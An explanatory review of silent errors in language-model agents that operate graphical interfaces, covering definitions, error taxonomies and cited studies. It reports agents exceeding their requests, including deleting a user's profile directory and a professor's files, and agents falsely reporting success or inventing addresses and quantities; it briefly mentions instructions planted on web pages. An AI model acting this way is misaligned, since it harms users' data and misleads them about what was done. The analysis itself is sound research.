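# Silent errors in language-model agents that operate graphical user interfaces

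## What is a silent error in an agent that operates software?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Developers have connected these models to other software that can carry out some of that text as instructions, such as to click at a point on the screen, type words or run a function. A language model that works this way, step by step toward a user's goal, is called an agent. Many agents now operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs), the windows, buttons, menus and fields through which a person uses a program. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* that more than 3,000 open-source applications of this kind appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within twelve months, alongside about 30 commercial products.

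A *silent error* is an action by the agent that takes effect, differs from what the user wanted, and raises no error signal. Suppose the user of a banking app says "Transfer 40 to Robert", and the app opens its transfer screen with 40 euros in the amount field and Robin's name in the payee field. Robin is a real contact, the balance covers the sum, and the form is valid, so the software displays no error. Other mistakes often produce an error message, which the agent can read and then try something else.

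The two names come from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025), which uses them to explain how an assistant should handle corrections. The user can say "No, to Robert", and a well-built assistant will change the payee, but the user has to notice the mistake first.

### Two ways to operate a program

A *computer-use agent* operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. In van Dam's simplified account, the system sends the model the user's request with a screenshot, a map of the available applications and some instructions. The model drafts a plan and turns its first step into a low-level action, typically a click at specific x and y coordinates. A separate component performs the click, the system takes a screenshot of the changed screen, and the model uses it to choose the next click. The cycle repeats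 until the plan is complete.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a current version of the same loop. The model can request 17 operations, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing, and zooming in on part of the screen. The developer's application performs each operation and returns a result. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another operation, which ordinarily marks the task as complete, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

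The model may also request several operations at once, such as a click on a search field, then some typing, then a screenshot. It chooses the text before it can see what the click did, and the text goes into whatever the click selected. The application need only return "OK" for the click, which confirms that the click took place but not what effect it had. If an operation fails, the application should skip the rest of the batch, but a click on the wrong spot does not count as a failure.

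An *embedded assistant* belongs to one program and acts by calling functions that the program exposes. A *function call* is a structured output in which a model names an operation and supplies its arguments. In van Dam's architecture, the developer writes a short description of each screen in the app. The credit-card screen, for instance, has two parameters, a new limit that must be a whole number and an action that must be "replace" or "cancel". When the user speaks, the app sends the request and these descriptions to the model. The model replies with a function call, such as `transfer` with the destination "Robert" and the amount 40. The app converts the call into a deep link, an internal address that opens the right screen and fills in its fields. The ViewModel, a component between the display and the underlying data, then returns a text version of what the user now sees.

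The ViewModel also supplies context. "Raise the amount to 40" refers to the transfer amount on one screen and the credit-card limit on another, so the model can choose correctly only if the prompt includes the current screen.

The designs differ mainly in how the agent learns what a control does. A computer-use agent has to infer it from the picture. Van Dam's example is a "Cancel" button in the middle of a checkout, which might close a pop-up window or abort the whole purchase. An embedded assistant gets the meaning from a description that the developer wrote. Van Dam argues, plausibly, that this makes the embedded assistant more reliable, but it can still make the Robin error. A precise description of the `transfer` function does not prevent that error, because the destination field accepts both names.

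The advantage of the computer-use agent is that it can work in applications that nobody built for automation, as Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* points out. The same announcement introduces a browser tool that falls between the designs. The agent gets a screenshot, but it also reads the structure of the web page and acts on a specific field or button instead of a position on the screen. Such mixtures are common. Of the 40 open-source projects that Shao and colleagues studied, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on a structural description of the interface alone, and 27% on both.

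A failure rate measured on websites is only weak evidence about desktop software, because platforms differ in how much of a program's state an agent can observe and in how risky the side effects of its actions are. For this reason, Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, object to the habit of grouping web, phone and desktop agents under one label.

### From the request to the changed state

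Several steps lie between the user's words and the changed data, and an error can occur at any of them. The table follows the bank transfer through these steps. The errors in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Step | In the banking app | A possible break |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Transfer 40 to Robert" | The speech recogniser writes "Robin" |
| Plan | Open the transfer screen and fill it in | The model plans to request money instead of sending it |
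| Function | `transfer` | The model picks the function for the credit-card screen |
| Arguments | Destination Robert, amount 40 | The model writes Robin as the destination |
| Screen element | Payee field, amount field, button to send | A click lands on the neighbouring button |
| Changed state | The bank holds an order to pay Robert 40 euros | The screen shows a confirmation, but the server has stored nothing |

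An embedded assistant largely skips the screen-element step because the deep link fills in the fields directly. For a computer-use agent, the function step matters little because its functions are only generic actions such as "click" and "type". Most of its work is finding the screen element or coordinates that correspond to an intended action, which researchers call *grounding*.

In the basic design, no later step compares its input with the original request. Once the model has written "Robin" into the call, the deep link, the screen and the fields can all work as the developer intended and still produce a correctly completed form for the wrong person.

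A wrong value in a minor argument can do as much damage as one in a major argument. Van Dam's `transfer` function has a yes-or-no parameter that indicates whether a request is a new transfer or a correction to the one on the screen. If the user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No, 40", the assistant should change the amount. If the user instead says "Also transfer 50 to Mary", it should begin a second transfer. With the wrong value, the correction would become a second payment or Mary's transfer would overwrite Robert's, and both are valid operations in the app.

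Silent errors also occur in ordinary office software. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind users of desktop applications, describes a user who asked for a footer with a centred page number. The agent found the page-number settings and inserted the number, but aligned it to the right. In another case, the user asked for a 3D pie chart, and the agent chose the first default option although the program offered both 2D and 3D versions. In both cases, the agent did most of what the user asked but missed one condition.

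Shao and colleagues give the broadest account of where failures occur in agents that work on live interfaces. They studied the software between the model and the screen, which captures the interface, performs the actions and reports back. From about 2,000 bug reports they confirmed 99 defects, then searched the other projects for the same faults, and ended with 335 confirmed failures. These are spread fairly evenly across four phases: observation (26%), reasoning and planning (31%), execution (about 24%) and feedback from the environment (18%). The percentages describe failures the researchers searched for, including crashes, so they don't measure how often an agent fails in normal use.

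One failure in that collection happened late in the chain. A user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent, to send a greeting through WhatsApp. The agent shrank its own window to a small transparent status panel that stayed on top of the desktop. It typed the greeting into the text field and clicked at the coordinates of the send button, but the panel lay over the button, so the operating system delivered the click to the panel. WhatsApp never sent the message. The plan, the choice of button and the coordinates were all correct, but the agent did not check which window would receive the click.

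### Success, clean failure and silent error

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the clearest set of definitions. Althoubi tested them on terminal commands and code edits, not on graphical interfaces, but they do not depend on the setting.

An agent issues an action, and the intended effect of that action defines a target, T. A checker inspects the action before it runs and either admits it or refuses it. If the checker admits the action, the system carries it out and produces a realized effect, R. Three outcomes are possible:

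- *Success*: R matches T.
- *Clean failure*: the checker refuses the action, or the action does not take effect. The agent learns of this and can retry.
- *Silent failure*: the action takes effect, but R differs from T, and nothing raises a signal.

The researcher must specify T before anything runs. Otherwise, they could only infer silent failures from later symptoms and would not count those without symptoms.

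In the banking app, a clean failure would be a call with the destination "Rob" when the user has no contact of that name. The app would return an error, the assistant would ask whom the user meant, and the user would lose only a few seconds. A call with the destination "Robin" is a worse mistake because the app accepts it as valid and returns no error.

Althoubi scores a checker on two measures. *Applicability* is the share of all actions that the checker admits and that turn out correct. *Safety* is one minus the silent rate, where the silent rate is the share of admitted actions that fail silently:

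applicability = correct admitted actions ÷ all actions

safety = 1 − (silent failures ÷ admitted actions)

Suppose that, of 100 actions, 80 are correct, the checker rejects 12, and 8 are silently wrong. Applicability is 80/100, or 0.80. The silent rate counts only the 88 actions the checker admitted, so it is 8/88, or 9.1%, and safety is 90.9%. The two denominators are easy to confuse. If the checker had admitted the other 12 actions and the program had then rejected them, they would still be clean failures, but the silent rate would be 8/100, or 8%.

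Both measures are needed because a checker can improve one by worsening the other. A checker that refuses every action prevents all silent failures but is useless. Suppose a stricter checker also refuses 6 of the 8 silent failures, along with 10 of the correct actions. Applicability falls to 0.70, and the silent rate falls to 2/72, or 2.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with a needless refusal. The measures don't capture this, because they count a payment to the wrong person and a badly aligned page number as one silent failure each.

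These rates are also for single actions, while most tasks take many. If every admitted action had an independent 9.1% chance of a silent failure, a sequence of ten would have no silent failures only about 39% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and an agent sometimes repairs an earlier mistake, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly the problem can grow.

A graphical interface may also ignore a click and display no message, a case that fits none of the three outcomes well. It is not a silent failure on Althoubi's definition, because nothing has taken effect, and it is not a clean failure, because nobody has learned of the problem. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes ignored clicks among the faults it introduces into test websites. If the agent carries on as though the click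 had worked, it may end by reporting a change that never happened.

### Two gaps

How many errors these definitions cover depends on what one takes as the target. Althoubi's checker uses the text of the action and the local environment, such as the installed tools or the current file. It tests only whether the action as written can be carried out validly and without ambiguity. It has no access to what the model was trying to do, and it does not assess whether the change is a good idea.

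In the bank transfer example, the action as written is `transfer`, with destination Robin and amount 40, and it produces a form with Robin and 40 in it. R matches T, so the action counts as a success. It counts as a silent failure only if T is the form the user meant, which has Robert in it.

An error can arise between what the user meant and the action the agent chose, or between that action and its effect. Both kinds are silent errors from the user's side, but Althoubi's definition covers only the second. Althoubi acknowledges that it excludes an edit that lands in the right place but contains a logical mistake. In a typical error of the second kind, the agent writes a sound instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but the file shifts by one line before the edit is applied, and the edit overwrites the wrong lines. The WhatsApp click is also an error of the second kind, while Robin,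 the right-aligned page number and the flat pie chart are examples of the first.

For a computer-use agent, the boundary between the first and second gaps depends on how one defines the action. If the action is "press Send", a click 30 pixels too low is an error in the second gap. If the action is "click at these coordinates", the same click is exactly what the agent specified, so the error is in the first gap. It is more useful to define actions by their meaning, such as pressing a certain button or filling in a certain field.

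*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how GUI agents fail, records a grounding error only when the model's written reasoning names the correct target but the executed click misses it. If the reasoning names a different target, the study puts the failure in another category, such as a wrong decision or a misreading of the screen. This rule is workable, but it depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of the model's intended target.

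A developer can test for the second gap without knowing anything about the user, by comparing the effect with the action. Testing for the first gap requires independent evidence of what the user meant, and often the only record of that is the request itself, which may be short and ambiguous. If the user asks the agent to send money to Robert and has two contacts with that name, even a perfect comparison of the call with the request would not show which one the user meant.

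### Silent to whom?

An error can be silent for the program, for the agent or for the user, and these come apart.

Shao and colleagues count 119 of their 335 failures as wrong behaviour without a fail-stop signal (a crash or an error that halts the run). In these cases, the software is silent. The Robin transfer is silent in this sense because a payment to Robin breaks no rule.

After a silent error, the agent gets no error flag, but what it receives can still show the mistake. In van Dam's design, the model receives a text version of the filled-in screen, which contains the name "Robin". The model could detect the error by comparing that text with the request. Similarly, a computer-use agent gets a screenshot that shows the page number on the right. The agent may well not make the comparison, though. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without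 checking the results.

In other cases the screen is wrong. Yin and colleagues made some of their test pages display "Saved" although the server had stored nothing. A screenshot taken right after the click would show only that message, so the agent has to read the record again to detect the error. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through the screen with agents that work through typed commands, found that the screen-based agents often relied on visible feedback and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved settings.

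The user may have more evidence than the agent or less. Someone who looks at the transfer screen can see Robin's name. Van Dam wants the app to highlight the elements it has acted on and to say aloud how it understood the request. For control rooms, where mistakes have serious consequences, Van Dam proposes that the user confirm a preview before anything happens. Someone who has put the phone away sees neither the name nor the highlighting. The blind users in *Are We There Yet?* may not notice a misplaced page number even while the document is open, unless a screen reader announces the alignment.

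All silent errors lack an error signal, but many leave plain evidence on the screen or in the program's data that a check can use. An error can also come to light without a check. Robert will ask about his money sooner or later, but by then the payment to Robin may be hard to reverse.

### False success, overreach and attacks

Papers use the word "silent" for several different things, and readers can easily confuse the figures reported for each.

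*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines *false success* as a mismatch between the agent's claim that a task is complete and the state of the environment. For example, an airline agent tells a customer about a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. The opposite is an honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not finish or hands the customer to a person. Advani's cases come from customer-service agents and agents that operate apps through code, not from screen-based agents.

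False success can occur without a silent error, because the agent may have changed nothing. An agent can also make a silent error and describe the result truthfully, as when the banking assistant reports "I have prepared a transfer of 40 euros to Robin" but the payee should have been Robert. If it reports instead that Robert's transfer is ready, both failures are present. A silent error occurs at a single action, and the agent may repair it before the task is over, while false success describes how the whole task ends.

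Other papers use different terms for similar errors. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) uses "silent miscompletion" for a run in which the system reports success but the final state is wrong, and contrasts it with honest termination. Yin and colleagues use "belief failure" for a run that the agent ends as finished although a required change is missing, whether or not it claims success in words. Both terms are close to false success and apply to whole runs, so neither is a count of silently wrong actions.

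*Overreach* means doing what the user asked but also changing something that should have stayed as it was. Yin and colleagues score each task against a list of changes the agent must make and a list of data it must not touch. In their example, the user asks the agent to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. The agent fails if it marks only four, but it also fails if it marks all five and one unrelated message, because that message is on the second list. Overreach is a silent error by the general definition, but checking only for the requested change will not detect it.

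In a benchmark, researchers can write the second list, of what the agent should leave alone, in advance. Ordinary users almost never provide such a list, and they would have trouble doing so because it includes nearly everything. Yin and colleagues record overreach only when no required change is missing, so an agent that skips one invoice and marks a stranger's message counts as a belief failure. Their overreach figures will therefore tend to understate how often agents touch the wrong data.

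An attacker can cause the same wrong payment. If an agent follows hidden text on a web page telling it to pay Robin, the bank's records may look the same as they would after a slip. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for actions that do not serve the user's request, and separates these cases by cause. One category covers actions that follow malicious instructions planted in the environment. Another covers harmful actions that result from the agent's own limitations, such as faulty reasoning, and a third covers actions that are irrelevant to the task but do no direct harm, such as opening an unrelated application. Althoubi draws a similar distinction by assuming that the agent is buggy, not malicious.

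The distinction is useful in practice because a filter can search for the text of planted instructions but has no such text to find when an agent confuses two contacts. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, an agent might read an innocent notice on a web page, such as a reminder to update payee details, and act on it although the user didn't ask it to. This is the agent's own mistake because no one planted the notice, even though the agent followed words that were not the user's.

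## How does a request become the wrong function, object or value?

To carry out a request, an agent has to choose an operation, the object to apply it to, the values to use and how much of the data to change. A mistake in any of these choices can produce an action that the program accepts. The agent may also leave out part of the request, such as a "no", or add a detail the user never gave.

Researchers have counted many of these mistakes, but mostly in systems that write function calls, specifications or code, where they can compare the output with the request piece by piece. For agents that work through the screen, the evidence is mainly individual cases. For instance, users have reported wrong dates, excess quantities and made-up addresses, but their reports don't show how often these errors occur.

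### Wrong function

Many programs have functions that differ only slightly. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-controlled program for exploring a social network of 788 students in virtual reality. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turns each command into a sequence of actions from a list of fifteen and writes a database query for each action that needs data.

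Even this short list contains functions that are easy to confuse. `deselect` clears the current selection and leaves the colours alone, while `reset` changes the colours. "Bring them closer to me" requires `move`, but "project them onto the floor" requires `layout`. The developers explained these distinctions in the prompt. Without that explanation, the model might call `reset` when the user says "clear the selection", which would wipe the user's colour scheme without the program reporting an error.

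With the distinctions in place, the system passed all 120 ordinary test commands and 89.8% of 49 harder ones, which included rare actions and long chains of actions. In one kind of failure, the model converted an unusually phrased command into the nearest available action.

A longer list of functions contains more similar ones. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes earlier work that reduces confusion between functions by showing the model only those it needs for the next step. The order of the list may matter too. Language models can show *position bias*, favouring an option because of its place in a list. Van Dam cites a study of this bias in models judging answers rather than choosing functions.

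In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models assign 405 what-if questions to eleven types of analysis, a choice much like picking a function. A business user might ask, for example, how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. To guard against position bias, the researchers shuffled the list of types and took the majority of three answers to each question. The models' labels still differed from the human ones in 119 cases, and the models were wrong in 102 of these. Typically they read too much into the phrasing, or confused an analysis of the whole data set with an analysis of one part of it. Position bias probably explains few of these errors, because the order varied.

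The evidence that agents operating a screen choose the wrong function is anecdotal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. One interviewee asked an agent to search for information, open a spreadsheet application and create a file. The agent took "spreadsheet" to mean a questionnaire and produced a survey.

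The problem is older than language-model agents. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez, 2023) cites Motta and Quaresma's 2021 counts for Siri and Google Assistant. The assistants performed a different task from the requested one 40 times and added wrong details to an appointment 33 times. They gave an explicit error message only 11 times.

### Wrong entity

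An agent can also choose the right function and apply it to the wrong thing. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this an *entity binding failure*. The transfer to Robin instead of Robert is one. In their own example, an agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" correctly decides to send an email, but it picks the wrong Alex, attaches the wrong launch document or replies in the wrong thread.

An agent is likely to choose the wrong object or value when people share a name, when old and new versions of a document are stored together, or when one customer has several accounts. A phrase such as "tomorrow's sync" can also fit more than one meeting. The function call usually has room for only one candidate and no field for marking the choice as uncertain, so a call with the wrong choice looks just like a correct one.

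Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested five models with six methods of tool use on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. The agents never chose the wrong tool under any method, but under the methods that let them act directly, they acted on the wrong entity in 24.0–26.0% of runs.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around entities that are easy to confuse. They also treat any action on a truly ambiguous request as unsafe, because the agent has guessed. The perfect score for tool choice is similarly limited, since the tasks did not test choosing between similar tools. The result does show that an agent can get a perfect score in an evaluation of tool choice alone and still often act on the wrong thing.

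The risk of error grows with the number of references in a request, just as it grows with the number of actions in a task. To carry out "Send Alex the latest launch document", an agent must identify both the right person and the right document.

Users of screen-based agents described similar mix-ups in interviews with Zhang and colleagues. Some said an agent had failed to recognise the recipient of a message, either because of pronunciation or because the user's alias for a contact did not match the profile name. Another agent took the brand name Yidiandian literally, as the Chinese for "a little bit".

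An agent can also mistake one directory for another. In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a system, according to a Reddit post described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent was apparently using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. It mistook this unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted the user's whole profile directory.

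Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported another case in November. An agent asked to renumber some pages deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude. Whatever the agent had confused, it at least went beyond the request. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

The users noticed both deletions, and the agent admitted the mistake each time. The backup case happened on a command line, not in a graphical interface. Such news stories are a poor guide to how often agents confuse entities, because a missing folder attracts far more attention than a change to the wrong version of a document.

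### Wrong value, unit or date

A single preposition can determine the value a request calls for. In the study by Gathani and colleagues, one question was what would happen if a score rose *by* 0.5, and the model wrote a specification that set the score *to* 0.5. If the score had been 2.0, the analysis should have used 2.5. A check that the value is a number, or even that it lies in the permitted range, would accept both 0.5 and 2.5.

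In other specifications, the models gave the right number but didn't mark it as a percentage, so a relative change became an absolute one. One question was about which variables best predict an outcome. The specification set the number of variables to display to −5 instead of 5, so the program displayed the *least* predictive ones in the same kind of chart.

Agents can select the wrong dates in the same way. Zhang and colleagues quote a Reddit user who asked an agent to look up flights on the 19th and the 26th, but it selected the 18th and the 27th. Both were valid flight dates, so the website had no invalid input to reject.

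An assistant may also mistake part of the instruction for the value. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez asked Google Assistant to send a text message "that says the following" and then said something unintelligible. The assistant prepared a message that read "the following", but asked for confirmation before sending it.

Some requests can be read in more than one way. Two coders independently wrote down the intended analysis for each of the 405 what-if questions and initially disagreed on 179 (44.2%). One question was how the probability of customers leaving varies "for customers with 1 vs. 3 products". This could mean comparing two existing groups, or predicting what would happen if customers changed the number of products they hold. Discussion settled nearly all the disagreements, but an agent that acts on a request immediately has no chance to discuss it.

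A model with access to the screen can use it to fill in what a request leaves out. In the program that Lee and colleagues built, "color them red" applies to the nodes the user has selected, and "select the red nodes" depends on colours set by earlier commands. The system therefore keeps a table of every node's current appearance. If the model had only the words of the request, it would have to guess which nodes "them" meant.

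### Wrong scope

Scope is the part of the data that an action affects. An agent can get the scope wrong even when it has found the right command, because the command may affect more than its name suggests. *From Imperative to Declarative* (2025), a study of computer-use agents in office software, gives two examples. The "subscript" setting in Word's "Find and Replace" window applies to all the text in the field, not just the characters the agent has selected. A conditional-formatting rule in Excel applies to every cell in the selected region, including blank cells.

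The study gave agents an interface that removed most of the need to navigate menus, then classified the remaining failures. Of these, 42.9% came from ambiguous task descriptions and 28.6% from misunderstanding what a control does. The percentages are consistent with a total of 21 failures, so the sample was probably small. They also cover all failures, including any that were easy to notice.

An agent can also ignore the scope of a request. One what-if question was about "transactional emails", but the resulting specification had no filter, so the program calculated the open rate for all emails. In a Google Sheets task described on Reddit, an agent repeatedly selected the wrong column, often one next to the correct column.

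In one case from the study by Gathani and colleagues, a user wanted to know how far two kinds of advertising must rise to bring sales in one division above $950,000. The user asked only about weeks with fewer than 15,000 "affiliate impressions", a measure of how often people see certain advertisements. GPT-5 wrote a program with sliders, a heat map and a card that displayed this condition, but the condition had no effect. The program reported that the target was out of reach, with maximum sales of $933,027.

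The code used the condition only to calculate the starting values but trained the prediction model on all weeks. It also searched for a solution on a grid that was too coarse. The researchers' own system built a second program from an explicit specification of the same question, and that program found a solution with predicted sales of $1,253,612. A manager who relied on the first program would have given up on a target that the second predicted was achievable.

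### Lost constraints

Gathani and colleagues also gave 150 questions each to GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for a complete interactive program in a single step. Depending on the model, 17.3–44.7% of the attempts produced no working program, which the user would notice at once. Of the programs that did work, 35.5–81.9% misrepresented at least one part of the question.

The models most often misrepresented the objective, such as what to maximise, and the constraints, such as a spending limit. When a question stated an objective, the worst model misrepresented it 77.5% of the time, and the highest rate for constraints was 58.2%. The models got the outcome variable and the type of analysis right much more often.

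The researchers say this happens because nothing in the code requires a model to state the objective or the constraints. A program that predicts sales needs a variable for sales, but it can run without a limit on spending. The same reasoning suggests that when an assistant drops an argument, the error is more likely to go unnoticed if the argument is optional, because a call without a mandatory argument normally fails.

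An automated judge scored the programs and agreed with human scorers on 90% of a sample of 40. The questions were hard and the models are more than a year old, so current models probably do better.

In a second experiment, three models first translated each question into a specification with a named field for each part of the question, such as scope or objective. Of 1,215 specifications, 578 were wrong, and 520 of those (90%) still compiled into a plausible interface. The models still misunderstood questions, but the fields made the mistakes easier to find and correct. When human reviewers named the type of error and the model repaired it, the number of wrong specifications fell to 238. Some repairs caused new errors because the models also changed neighbouring fields. In one case, a filter that should have selected the rows to modify instead limited the entire analysis to those rows.

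### How the output format hides mistakes

In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of silent errors of this kind. They trained small language models to convert pizza orders into structured data that an ordering system can use, and tested whether the data's format affects the number of silent errors. The experiment involved no graphical interface, but the task resembles what an embedded assistant does when it fills in a function call.

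The researchers wrote the same orders in six formats that all carry the same information. A request for a pizza with pepperoni and extra cheese becomes `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` in the plain-word format and `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` in the symbolic one. Two others are JSON, a common format for function calls, and the s-expression, a notation with nested brackets that was the data set's original format.

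The models were Qwen3.5-0.8B, with about 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and LFM2.5-350M, with 350 million. The pool of training orders came in five sizes, and the researchers trained each model five times for every combination of format and pool size, for 300 runs in total. They then tested the models on 1,357 orders written by people.

Every test order ends in one of four ways: the output is correct, the output is readable but wrong (a silent error), the ordering system cannot read the output, or the model refuses the order. In the last two cases, the system can detect the failure and ask the customer again. The results below are for the larger model with the full training pool.

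| Format | Correct | Silently wrong | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| S-expression | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Key-value pairs | 85.9% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Shortened s-expression | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Plain words and the s-expression were almost equally accurate, but the s-expression had more than twice as many silent errors. On the smaller model, the silent error rates were 10.0% for plain words and 17.9% for the s-expression. The difference was statistically significant for both models at every pool size.

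In the table, silent errors fall by 5.8 percentage points from the s-expression to plain words. Correct orders rise by only 1.7 points, while unreadable outputs rise by 4.0. On balance, most of the drop in silent errors comes from mistakes that the model still makes but the system can now detect.

A format that nearly always parses can be misleading. JSON outputs were unreadable only 0.3% of the time, but almost all of the model's mistakes in JSON went through as valid orders. Bracketed formats probably hide mistakes because the brackets supply the structure, so the ordering system can read the output whatever topping is inside them. In the plain-word format, the system has to work out the structure from the words, so a misplaced word is more likely to make the line unreadable.

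Developers can prevent unreadable output entirely with constrained decoding, which lets a model produce only text that fits a given format. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this cannot make a well-formed command correct. It might also raise the rate of silent errors, because the model would have to produce a valid command in cases where it now produces an unreadable one.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, shorter formats did not leave less room for error. Replacing the labels in the s-expression with single letters shortened the output but lowered the larger model's accuracy by 10.6 points. Plain words were 7.8 points more accurate than symbols, although the two take almost the same number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Accuracy seems to improve when the output uses words that people ordinarily use.

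Negation is the clearest example. The plain-word format keeps the customer's phrase "no onions", whereas the other formats require a special symbol or a NOT construction. The larger model made a silent negation error in 2.0% of orders with the s-expression format and 0.2% with plain words.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer negation errors. Their counts support this for the smaller model and, on the larger model, for the comparison with JSON. When plain words replaced the s-expression on the larger model, however, the drop in swapped values accounted for more of the improvement. Swapped values fell from about 216 to 45 across the five training runs, while negation errors fell from about 133 to 15. The plain-word format did little to reduce errors in the number of pizzas or drinks, which make up 36% of the remaining silent errors. Dropped items make up another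 25%.

All of these results come from one data set with a small vocabulary and from models far smaller than those behind commercial agents. Ahmed and colleagues note that the effect may shrink in larger models. The four-way count of outcomes would still work for an assistant of any size, and it would show whether correct function calls increase along with valid ones.

### Corrections read as additions

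People often correct themselves in the middle of a request. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a model trained only on the original pizza data turns "a pizza with cheese, wait no cheese, only tomato sauce" into an order with both cheese and no cheese. It treats the correction as another instruction. An assistant can make the same mistake between two requests, for example by starting a second transfer when the user says "No, 40" to correct the amount of the first.

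The researchers therefore added corrected orders to the training data and tested the models on 600 orders whose correction phrases had not appeared in training. Depending on the format, the larger model applied the correction in 80–88% of orders but got the whole order right in only 63–75%. The smaller model applied the correction in 72–78% and got the whole order right in 49–63%. The larger model scored 5 to 9 points higher on phrases from its training data, which suggests that it had partly learned particular phrases rather than the general idea of a correction.

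Older assistants had trouble even with a request to repeat a question. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez gave commands such as "Set a reminder", waited for the assistant to ask for the missing details, and replied "huh?" In English, Google Assistant mostly treated "huh?" as the answer to its question.

### Invented arguments

An agent often has to fill in a field for which the user has given no value. A web form may not continue until the field is filled, so the agent can either ask the user or make up a value. Users told Zhang and colleagues about an agent that entered "example" as the delivery address because it did not have the real one. Another agent ordered far too much of a product when the user had not specified a quantity. One Reddit user reported that an agent had ordered two items without notice.

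Personal data can make an invented value more convincing. When Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez asked for directions to a street but made its name unintelligible, Google Assistant gave directions to the user's home address. An inattentive user might accept this because it is a real address and a common destination.

Models sometimes also invent a purpose for an action. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a screen, includes an instruction to click the button above a certain date. The model reasoned that a heart-shaped button would save the activity to the user's favourites, although the instruction did not mention favourites. A model that invents a purpose may choose a button that fits that purpose instead of the one the user described.

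In the pizza study, the larger model added items that the customer had never mentioned, about 10 per 100 orders with the s-expression and about 2 per 100 with plain words. The reports about web agents describe only single incidents, so they contain no comparable figure.

### Requests that no function can fulfil

Users do not always know what a program can do. If they ask for something the program does not support, the agent should tell them, but it may instead choose the function closest to the request.

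Lee and colleagues tested this with six commands that their program could not carry out, such as finding cycles in the network or a path through it. The system should have asked the user for clarification each time, but it did so for only three commands. For the other three, it made up actions and database queries. The queries were valid and ran without error, so the user would have received a picture of the network that looked like an answer. With only six commands, the true failure rate could be anywhere between 12% and 88%, but the result does show that the problem exists.

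The published prompts may explain these errors. In the first step, the model checks whether a command is too vague, and its prompt tells it to assume the command is clear unless it is "genuinely vague". A request to find cycles is clear, so it can pass this check even though the program cannot find them. The next step has to return at least one action for any actionable command, and none of the fifteen actions means "not supported". Lee and colleagues did not test whether these instructions caused the errors, but adding a "not supported" action would be an easy way to test this.

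The pizza models had the same weakness. The original training data contained only orders, and a model trained on it would turn "hehe hehe" into a pizza order. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added examples of inputs to refuse, including small talk, gibberish and items that were not on the menu. The models then refused 95.9–99.0% of such inputs, even when these used unfamiliar words. The hardest inputs to refuse were genuine orders with one unknown word inserted, and the larger model refused 86–96% of these.

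The models also refused 2.1–10.1% of the genuine orders in the test set. Most of the refused orders contained wording absent from the training data, including polite phrases. With the plain-word format, the larger model refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the rest. These refusals are clean failures, since the customer can order again.

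## How does a correct decision land on the wrong part of the screen?

A computer-use agent can choose the right function, object and value and still change the wrong thing. To turn that choice into a click or keystroke, it must read the screen correctly, find the right control, know what that control does in its current context, and act before the screen changes. The software that performs the click can also introduce errors.

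### Misread screens and hidden commands

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, the June 2026 study of how GUI agents fail, sorts failures into four kinds:

- *Cognitive failure*: the model misunderstands the task, the next step or the condition for success. This includes assuming that a failed click worked.
- *Visual state misunderstanding*: the model misreads the screen. One agent entered a formula in the "Total Hours" column of a spreadsheet instead of "Total Earned".
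- *Hidden operation blindness*: the right command is not visible until the agent opens a menu or uses a shortcut. One agent that had to create a folder pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- *Grounding error*: the model intends the right target, but the click misses it.

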